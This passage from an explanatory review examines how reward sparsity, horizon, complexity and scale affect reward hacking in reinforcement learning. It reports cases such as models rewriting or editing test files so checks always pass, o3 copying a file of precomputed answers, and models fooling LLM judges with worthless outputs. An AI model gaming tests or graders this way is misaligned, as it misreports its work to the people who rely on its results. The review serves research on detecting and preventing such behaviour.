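# How reward sparsity, environment complexity, time horizon and reward scale affect reward exploitation in reinforcement learning

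## What is reward exploitation, and what do sparsity, complexity, horizon and scale mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. A designer writes the rule that produces the reward, and the rule seldom captures everything the designer wants. Reward exploitation means earning high reward through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming, and they have documented it in video games, small simulated worlds and language models that write code. Several properties of the reward and the environment could make it more or less common: how sparse the reward is, how many parts it has, how far into the future rewards count in training, how long and hard the task is, and how large the reward values are. Most of the terms for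 these properties have more than one meaning in the literature, so it is easy to mistake an experiment on one meaning for evidence about another.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The trained program steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing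 the course normally.

The program that chooses the moves is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state (where the boats and targets are), the agent takes an action (a turn of the wheel), and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state; training adjusts that rule. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single race. Training tries to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

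$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1-t} \gamma^{i} \, r_{t+i}$$

where $r_{t+i}$ is the reward that arrives $i$ steps after the present step $t$, the episode ends at step $T$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so training favours policies that get there sooner. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. (Textbooks also use "exploitation" for an agent's use of what it already knows, as opposed to exploring. That sense has nothing to do with the boat.)

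*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the race in a gridworld small enough to work out the rewards by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and four of the cells carry an arrow pointing clockwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A boat that sails round the ring alternates between arrow cells and plain ones, so its net rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1. A boat that repeatedly steps onto one arrow cell and back off it gets the same sequence. Both earn 50 over an episode of 100 steps, and their returns are equal under any discount factor. The loop earns more than the race in CoastRunners, but equal reward is apparently enough for an agent to learn the loop here. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the same gridworld,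 notes that an agent trained on this reward alone discovers the loop by itself.

DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make a distant goal easier to learn. If so, adding this reward changed which policy was best.

### Language-model agents

Most of the recent evidence concerns agents built on language models. In these agents, the model is the policy, and the state is the conversation and the files so far. An action is a piece of text, which may be a command to a tool such as a file editor. Reinforcement learning usually comes after the model has learned from large amounts of text. In one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests on the model's code, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples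 several attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test that checks the solution. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes.

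### Exploitation, failure and overfitting

The game score and the passing test are proxy rewards: training uses them in place of the intended objective, which is what the designer wants. Anyone who wants to study exploitation has to measure the intended objective separately. Leike and colleagues gave every gridworld a second scoring function, hidden from the agent. For the boat race it counts clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement, so laps score well and the back-and-forth loop scores about zero. In *Countdown-Code* the hidden check is arithmetic on the original puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues count an exploit whenever the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. (Formal work goes further and calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the intended return.)

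An agent that scores badly on both measures has failed, though failure can be hard to distinguish from exploitation. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained small language models on text versions of the gridworlds. In one of these, the agent must cross an island to a goal without touching water. Several models learned to walk into the water, probably because they mistook it for the goal. Doing so ended the episode, which stopped the penalty of 1 per step. The reward did drive this unwanted behaviour, but it counts as failure because the proxy and the intended objective are the same function in this gridworld, and the models scored poorly on it.

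Overfitting also differs from reward exploitation. An overfitted policy does what the designer wanted in its training environment but fails elsewhere, while an exploiting agent already defeats the purpose of the task during training. Another of the gridworlds tests for overfitting by moving a bridge over lava one cell up or down after training. Code that memorises the answers to a set of visible tests is a borderline case. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts such special-casing as an exploit. That seems right where the visible tests supply the score and the program does not do its job, though calling it overfitting would not be badly wrong.

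Outside toy problems, the intended objective often has no exact measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies written answers that a language model grades against a list of criteria. It scores the same answers again with a panel of three stronger models, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The gap between the two scores estimates how far the trained model has learned to exploit its own grader. This method misses faults in the criteria, since both scores use the same list, and tricks that fool the whole panel.

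Other studies look for the exploit itself. Thaman's benchmark uses fixed rules to classify each run's logs and scores correctness separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant exploits in text games, such as a hidden file that contains the solution, and flag any run that uses one.

Exploit rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable. The studies also count different units. Khalifa and colleagues count single attempts, while Roth and colleagues count trajectories, which may hold several games in a row, and mark a trajectory if any of its games contains an exploit. If a model exploited 10 percent of games independently, its rate over three-game trajectories would be $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27 percent. The games are not independent, because a model that has used an exploit once in a trajectory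 tends to use it again, so the rate would be lower than 27 percent.

### How sparse is a reward?

A sparse reward arrives at few steps, often only on success. A dense reward arrives at many steps, or for partial progress. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, turn the difference into a number. They treat the environment as a graph in which every transition, from a state through an action to a next state, is an edge. Let $E$ be the set of all edges and $E^+$ the set of edges whose reward exceeds the base reward, the amount that an ordinary step brings. The reward density is

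$$D = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

and the reward is sparse when $D$ is above zero but far below 1. The definition sets no threshold. It lets one rank environments, and little more.

The gridworld boat race has eight cells and four possible moves, which give 32 transitions, counting bumps into the wall. Four of them carry the boat onto an arrow cell in the right direction, so the density is 4/32, or 0.125. Density is a property of the map, but how often an agent meets a reward also depends on its policy. Both the lap and the loop, for example, collect the bonus at every second step. Nobody can list all the transitions for a language-model agent, so a practical substitute would be the share of rewarded steps in sampled episodes. A single reward at the end of 50 actions gives 0.02.

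Density alone is also a poor guide to how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts show this with a maze of 101 transitions, three of which lead to the goal, for a density of about 0.030. They then disabled up to four unrewarded transitions, which raised the density to as much as 3/97, or about 0.031. An agent moving at random for 200,000 steps, in episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps, reached the goal less often as the density rose, presumably because the disabled moves had been useful. The example shows that a task can get harder as its density rises, but because the change in density was tiny, it gives no idea how often this happens.

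In the paper's other, more informative experiment, several agents have to cross laser beams to reach an exit, and in the original task crossing earns no reward. The modified versions add a reward for each agent's first crossing of each beam, delivered between zero and four steps late. By the paper's count, reward density was the same in every modified version, but across 30 random seeds the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing. So the place and timing of rewards matter as well as their number. Density also doesn't measure whether an agent can repeat a rewarded transition without making progress, which is what makes the boat's loop possible.

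### Horizon

Episode length is the number of steps before the environment resets, at most 100 in the original gridworlds. The optimisation horizon is the number of steps ahead from which rewards can influence the current action during training, and it depends largely on the discount factor, $\gamma$. Murphy gives the rule of thumb that $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ means looking ahead roughly $T$ steps, so 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps and 0.99 to about 100. Leike and colleagues add up rewards over an episode without discounting, but they trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward on the last of 100 steps counted about 37% as much as the same reward on the first.

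These two quantities can vary independently, and *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, lists them as separate parts of a task's specification. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model writes tests for a program in the first step of an episode and the program itself in the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for reward that arrives at the second, so training can favour tests that are trivially easy to pass. The paper's proposed method, also called MONA, credits each step only with its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. This is equivalent to $\gamma = 0$, an optimisation horizon of one step, although the episode still has two steps.

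Task length is the amount of work a task takes. A lap of the gridworld takes eight steps whether the episode lasts 50 or 500. Thaman varies task length by chaining two to seven subtasks and uses chain length as a proxy for "longer-horizon" behaviour. This common phrase can be misleading, because a longer chain doesn't change the optimisation horizon the model had in training.

### Complexity

In the simplest sense, complexity is the size of the state and action spaces. The boat race has eight positions and four moves, while a language model with command-line access has more possible actions than anyone could list.

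People often call a task complex when they mean that it is hard to do properly, which is better called honest difficulty. Thaman measures it by the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs, which was 12 for the standard tasks and 23 for the hard ones. Roth and colleagues raise it by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and they report how often a model wins the games in which it used no exploit. Both measures leave out the runs that ended in an exploit, so they make the tasks look easier than they are if models exploit mainly where they would otherwise have failed.

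Honest difficulty should be compared with exploit difficulty, the effort needed to find and carry out the exploit. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent must pick certain records out of a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model instead found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, using two calls.

A complex environment may also contain more possible exploits. Roth and colleagues control this number by planting the exploits themselves, and Thaman keeps the available exploits the same between standard and hard versions of a task. In an ordinary environment, nobody knows how many exploits exist. Larger environments will tend to have both longer honest routes and more exploits, so a finding that exploitation rises with "complexity" is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter held fixed.

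### Scale

Reward scale can refer to the size of all the rewards together. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, every return also grows tenfold, so the ranking of policies does not change. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the learning algorithm, whose updates may grow with the rewards.

The scale of one reward relative to another can change which policy is best. One gridworld gives 50 for reaching the goal, subtracts 1 per step, and subtracts 30 for stepping on a certain cell on the short route while a supervisor is present. A penalty of 30 outweighs any shortcut that saves fewer than 30 steps. If the penalty were 1, a shortcut that saved two steps would be worth taking in front of the supervisor. The same issue arises with any composed reward, which combines several component rewards by addition or otherwise. The gridworld boat race has a composed reward, with a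 penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 3.

### Training studies and tests of trained models

A training study varies a factor while the agent learns, whereas a test of trained models varies it after training, when the policy is fixed. Much of the evidence from 2026 comes from tests of trained models. Thaman ran 13 models from four companies through the same tasks, Roth and colleagues compared 12 on their games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses planted exploits in command-line tasks. Outside researchers can test models that they could not afford to retrain, but these tests cannot show how reward density, the discount factor or reward scale affect learning. Either kind of study can vary task length and honest difficulty, but a test shows only how a fixed policy responds to longer or harder tasks, and a model trained on such tasks might learn to behave differently.

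Çağatan and Zhao did both in the boat race. Among the finished models, GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the proxy and 12.7 on the hidden measure, which uses a different scale. These averages barely reveal the loop, which became clear only from individual trajectories. Çağatan and Zhao could not trace the difference between the models to reinforcement learning because the companies do not disclose their training methods, so they trained open models themselves. Before reinforcement learning, these models scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between proxy and hidden reward. Afterwards, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about +22 on the proxy but ended near 0 on the hidden measure, where sailing laps would have earned about +50. This is good evidence that training on the proxy produced the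 loop, although the runs of the largest model stopped before they had fully converged. The comparison did not vary sparsity, horizon or reward scale, so it does not isolate their effects.

Thaman found exploits in 0.6 percent of evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent of evaluations of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the whole later stage of training differs between the two.

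One weakness of training studies is that they usually cover few models. When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, using the same puzzles, reward and editable test file, only two learned to exploit the test file. A study that varied reward density in only one of those eight models could easily have found no exploitation at any density.

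## What has to happen before an agent exploits its reward?

Four things have to happen before an agent ends up exploiting its reward. The exploit has to earn more reward than doing the task as intended. The agent has to find the exploit while exploring. Training then has to make the exploit more likely, and the agent has to keep using it rather than switch to the intended behavior or another exploit. An agent may never learn an exploit that is available and earns full reward, as happened with six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained on their arithmetic puzzles.

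A single change to a task can help an exploit in one of these ways and hinder it in another. If a designer makes a coding task harder, honest attempts fail more often, so an exploit earns more reward by comparison. But if the harder version also has more files and more possible commands, the agent may take longer to find the exploit by chance. A study that records only the final exploit rate cannot separate the two effects.

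### The exploit has to pay more than honest work

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy reward leaves any room for exploitation. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the intended one. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two rewards are a hackable pair if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

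$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and an intended reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. If the set contains no such policies, the pair of rewards is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms. If the robot may also act at random, this proxy is hackable too. It ranks cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) above cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten (worth 1.9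 on average), because the first earns 1 on the proxy and the second earns an average of 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Two rewards are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

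The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose which policy to follow throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward gives every policy the same expected return. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Its expected return is a weighted average of theirs, so it rises steadily with $\lambda$ under both rewards. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same expected return as this mixture at some $\lambda = \alpha$ under the proxy and some $\lambda = \beta$ under the intended reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them would earn more than $\pi$ under one reward and less under the other, making the pair hackable. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy,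 and both rewards give the same ranking of policies.

An ordinary stochastic policy has no such memory and chooses afresh in each state, so the proof for these policies takes another route. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is linear in these visit counts. If a policy gives every action some probability, small adjustments to it can shift the visit counts in any direction that the environment allows. Unless two linear functions rise in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

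The theorem still holds if we leave out absurd policies and consider only those whose return is close to the best possible, or only those that are almost deterministic. But a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, always allows some nontrivial unhackable pair of reward functions.

Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot separate dangerous proxies from harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition makes no distinction between a tiny loss and a large one, and it does not account for how likely training is to reach the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which optimising hand-made proxies led to exploitation in five of nine settings.

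An agent gains from an exploit only if the exploit earns more reward than the agent can currently earn by doing the task honestly. With a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit and a correct solution both earn 1, so the exploit earns more on average only if it succeeds more often. An exploit that works 90 percent of the time would greatly raise the average reward of an agent that solves 10 percent of its tasks, but would lower it for an agent that solves 95 percent.

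### Exploration has to find it

Suppose an agent picks at random among four actions, and the exploit is one particular sequence of five. A single attempt hits on it with probability $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. The chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

If the exploit takes ten actions, the chance per attempt falls to about 1 in a million, and an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. The agent would need roughly a million attempts to get back to 62 percent.

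Most real exploits are easier to find than this, because many different action sequences produce the same exploit. Language models also don't act at random. If a model's starting policy chose the right action nine times in ten at each of the ten steps, about one attempt in three would carry out the exploit. Whether training finds an exploit therefore depends on how often the starting policy produces it, which depends on the policy's earlier training as well as the exploit's length.

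The AI company Prime Intellect measured the effect of this starting frequency in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write stories about an ancient forest. The reward favoured stories that contained a certain word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 training steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
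|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

In practice, a very rare exploit may never turn up during a training run. With 128 stories per step, a run produces 12,800 stories, so a word that occurs once in a million stories would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing. Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe, and that rare ones just take longer, therefore goes somewhat too far. The true frequencies of the three rarest words are also uncertain, because their starting percentages match counts of 1, 2 and 3 stories out of 640.

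The wording of the prompt also affected when the take-off came. In runs that rewarded the word "silver", an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours moved the take-off from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 in a model with three billion parameters. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. Telling the model it could optimise for any scoring pattern had no consistent effect. The smaller model took off at step 51, and the larger one did not take off within 100 steps.

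The research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, from adding a certain comment to altering the inputs from which the checker computes its expected answers. Each kind of exploit had a checker that was vulnerable to it, and another checker, meant to be secure, tested whether the code worked. The problem descriptions contained hints, written as logs or specifications, from which a model could work out the exploit. The group trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried single and repeated attempts, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to exploit very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about five times more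 slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstated the exploitation, because some of it came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed the weaker checker.

To find out whether the models lacked the ability to exploit or the tendency to do so, EleutherAI fine-tuned several of them on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent. So Qwen could carry out many of these exploits but seldom tried them, and reinforcement learning has few chances to reinforce a behavior that a model seldom tries.

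The contrast with the planted keywords probably has more than one cause. A single word is easy to produce, and it was rewarded on every prompt. EleutherAI spread its rewards over 26 exploits, so learning one would help little with the others unless the model generalised between them, which the group suspects Qwen 3 models tend not to do.

Earlier training can lead a model to attempt exploits it would otherwise not try. After their first experiment, Khalifa and colleagues took the models that had not learned to exploit and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions passed the test, but about 1.2 percent did so by cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never exploited before reinforcement learning, but several began to within its first 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up exploiting in 96 percent of its attempts. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero,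 and two smaller models remained below 20 percent. In another experiment, with three small models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share that cheated. Exploitation began later with 5 percent than with 10 or 20 percent, which is good evidence that the cheating examples themselves led to the exploitation.

A model's first exploits may not be deliberate. EleutherAI's follow-up, *reward hacking indicators*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, and the model began to produce exploits that were not among them. At an early checkpoint, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass" in 62.5 percent of 56 exploits. Later, the share was 16.7 percent of 192. The more complicated exploits tended to appear later, as the calculation for ten actions would suggest. Because the model learned from examples rather than reward,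 the results show what a model comes to try, but not how reinforcement would have changed that behavior.

### Training has to reinforce it

Once an agent has tried an exploit, the learning algorithm decides how much more likely to make it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the $G$ attempts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

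$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage. With pass-or-fail rewards and $k$ successes in a group of $G$ attempts, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$.

In a group of 16, a lone success therefore gets a weight of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. If nine attempts succeed, each gets $\sqrt{7/9}$, or about 0.88. (Programs that compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$ give 3.75 and 0.85.) The algorithm does not distinguish exploits from honest solutions, so an exploit among 15 failures gets more than four times the weight it would get alongside eight honest successes.

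*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the size of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This is 0.24 for the group with one success and 0.50 for the group with nine, so the group with nine moves the model about twice as far. But eight ninths of that group's push towards success goes to the honest solutions, which leaves the exploit a share of about 0.055, compared with 0.24 when the exploit is the only success.

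When all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training therefore doesn't reinforce an exploit if every honest attempt in its group also earns that reward.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty, and proposes a variant that only subtracts the mean. In that variant, the lone success gets an advantage of 0.94 and each of the nine gets 0.44. An exploit among failures still has the larger advantage, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 4.

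In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how discovery and reinforcement work together. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and a second language model judged its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model gave these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce 14 patterns of this kind at various rates. They also measured how often each judge accepted each pattern. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewards it collects per training step at the outset, which is the product of its production rate, its acceptance rate and the 256 responses in a step. A pattern that makes up 4 percent of the responses, and that the judge accepts 63 percent of the time, has an exposure of about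 6.5.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 33 runs that started from these fine-tuned models, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in six of the 12, and predictions based only on the model's starting frequency in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than would occur by accident. In six further runs, with only two patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, the pattern with the higher exposure again took over each time.

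All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, a pattern took hold on the hard set and none did on the easy set. Lyu and colleagues point to the advantage, which was about 2.6 times as large for an accepted exploit on hard problems as on easy ones. But the difference in reward between an exploit and an ordinary attempt may explain as much as this stronger reinforcement does. On the easy problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67 percent of all responses early in training, so a pattern that they accepted 63 percent of the time earned no more reward than an ordinary attempt. On the hard problems they accepted only 19 to 23 percent, so a pattern with the same acceptance rate would have earned more. The two sets also came partly from different sources.

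Prime Intellect found exploitation on easy tasks as well. The model had to write short texts that met a list of constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences and no commas. The reward was a weighted sum of a visible part for meeting the constraints and a hidden part for using the word "silver". When the visible part was an average over seven constraints, half the texts contained the word after 77 steps. This took 38 steps when a text had to meet every constraint to get any visible reward, which the model almost never managed, and 47 steps when only the easiest constraint counted, which the model always met. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, also made the word spread faster, apparently because the ban limited how far the visible reward could rise.

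Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible reward separates good attempts from bad ones only while the model is still improving on it. Once all the texts score alike on the constraints, only the word sets them apart. This agrees with the formula for the advantage but does not explain every result. When the visible reward averaged all the constraints, it rose further than with seven, yet the word spread sooner, after 58 steps. Each configuration has only one result, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

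Easy tasks did not protect against exploitation here because the word earned extra reward even when the model solved the task correctly. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, an exploit and a correct answer earned the same reward of 1, so a model that usually succeeded had nothing to gain from the exploit.

An agent can also learn an exploit sooner when the exploited behaviour tends to accompany good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a blessing, to a language-model judge's score. Exploitation appeared in six of eight settings. On medical questions, the model began exploiting blessings around step 68 and self-praise only around step 460. Early in training, blessings had been about equally common in good and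 bad answers, whereas self-praise had been more common in bad ones. Within each dataset, the more a feature tended to appear in good rather than bad answers, the sooner the model exploited it. Six settings are few, but the mechanism is plausible, since training that favours good answers also favours whatever else they contain. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two settings were too rare for the model to find in time.

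Even when we know how often a model exploits at the start of training, it is hard to predict when exploitation will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with two known exploits. Models that exploited more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach 50 percent exploits, and runs with identical settings reached that level at different times. Sampling more attempts per problem could make this happen sooner, because each group of attempts is more likely to contain an exploit. If a model exploits in 1 percent of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15 percent chance of containing an exploit, and a group of 64 has a 47 percent chance.

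### The exploit has to last

A model may try an exploit early, drop it, and return to it later. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the function that tested their code. For about the first ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests, but the model's own code failed the new checks. These attempts earned little reward, so the models went back to solving the problems. Around step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, this time with tests that only printed a message and always passed, and these attempts soon dominated. Both models showed this pattern with five random seeds.

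To find out what brought the exploit back, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to training. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to exploiting. This is stronger evidence than comparing easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same. On easier problems without a limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving them without the exploit to the end of training, while Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer, returned to it.

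Once an exploit has taken over, GRPO does little to remove it. If all 16 attempts in a group pass the test, whether honestly or by exploiting it, every advantage is zero. An honest attempt that fails among 15 successful exploits gets an advantage of −3.87, so training discourages the attempts through which the model might have improved. In the keyword experiments, Prime Intellect found that differences in hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the take-off, then fell back to zero as nearly every text came to include the word. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models gave up correct solutions they had been producing before. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can counter such a takeover.

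A new exploit often replaces an old one. In several of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern later displaced the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often. The first pattern had become dominant because it collected rewards fastest at the start. Once it filled most of the groups, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate could still earn more than the average. Blocking a single exploit may therefore delay exploitation only briefly. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the dominant pattern, a different one took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had.

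## Do sparse rewards make exploitation more or less likely than dense ones?

Denser rewards can make exploitation more or less likely. Extra rewards give the agent credit for genuine attempts that only partly succeed, which makes an exploit less attractive by comparison. But if the agent can collect the extra rewards without finishing the task, they give it a new way to exploit the reward. The second effect has a well-developed theory. The few experiments that directly compare dense and sparse rewards have conflicting results.

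A coding task with ten tests illustrates both effects. Suppose an agent's honest programs pass six of the tests on average, but pass all ten only 2 percent of the time. The agent can also try a trick that makes the checker report ten passes. The trick works half the time and otherwise earns nothing. If the reward is 1 for passing all ten tests and 0 otherwise, honest attempts earn 0.02 on average and the trick earns 0.5, or 25 times as much. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and the trick still earns 0.5, so training no longer favours it.

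The fractional reward also gives credit to programs that previously received none. A program that returns an empty list for every input might pass four of the ten tests. If an agent's genuine attempts pass only three on average, it gets more reward by returning the empty list, and it may stop trying to solve the problem.

### Shaping and the bicycle

Reinforcement-learning researchers borrowed the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for steps towards the desired behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) applied it to an agent that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. A reward for arriving would teach a beginner almost nothing, because a beginner falls over long before it gets there.

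An obvious way to guide such a cyclist is to pay it for getting closer. Suppose the route is a row of cells. The agent earns 1 whenever it moves a cell closer to the goal, nothing when it moves away, and a further 10 on arrival, which ends the episode. From the cell next to the goal, finishing earns 11. The agent can instead back off one cell and return, over and over, for a reward of 1 at every second step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, this is worth

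$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

or about 4.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 50 when $\gamma = 0.99$. So the best policy finishes the ride in the first case and never arrives in the second. The gridworld boat that steps on and off one arrow cell exploits the same flaw, a reward for progress with no matching charge for undoing it.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, its potential. For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

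$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original one. Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

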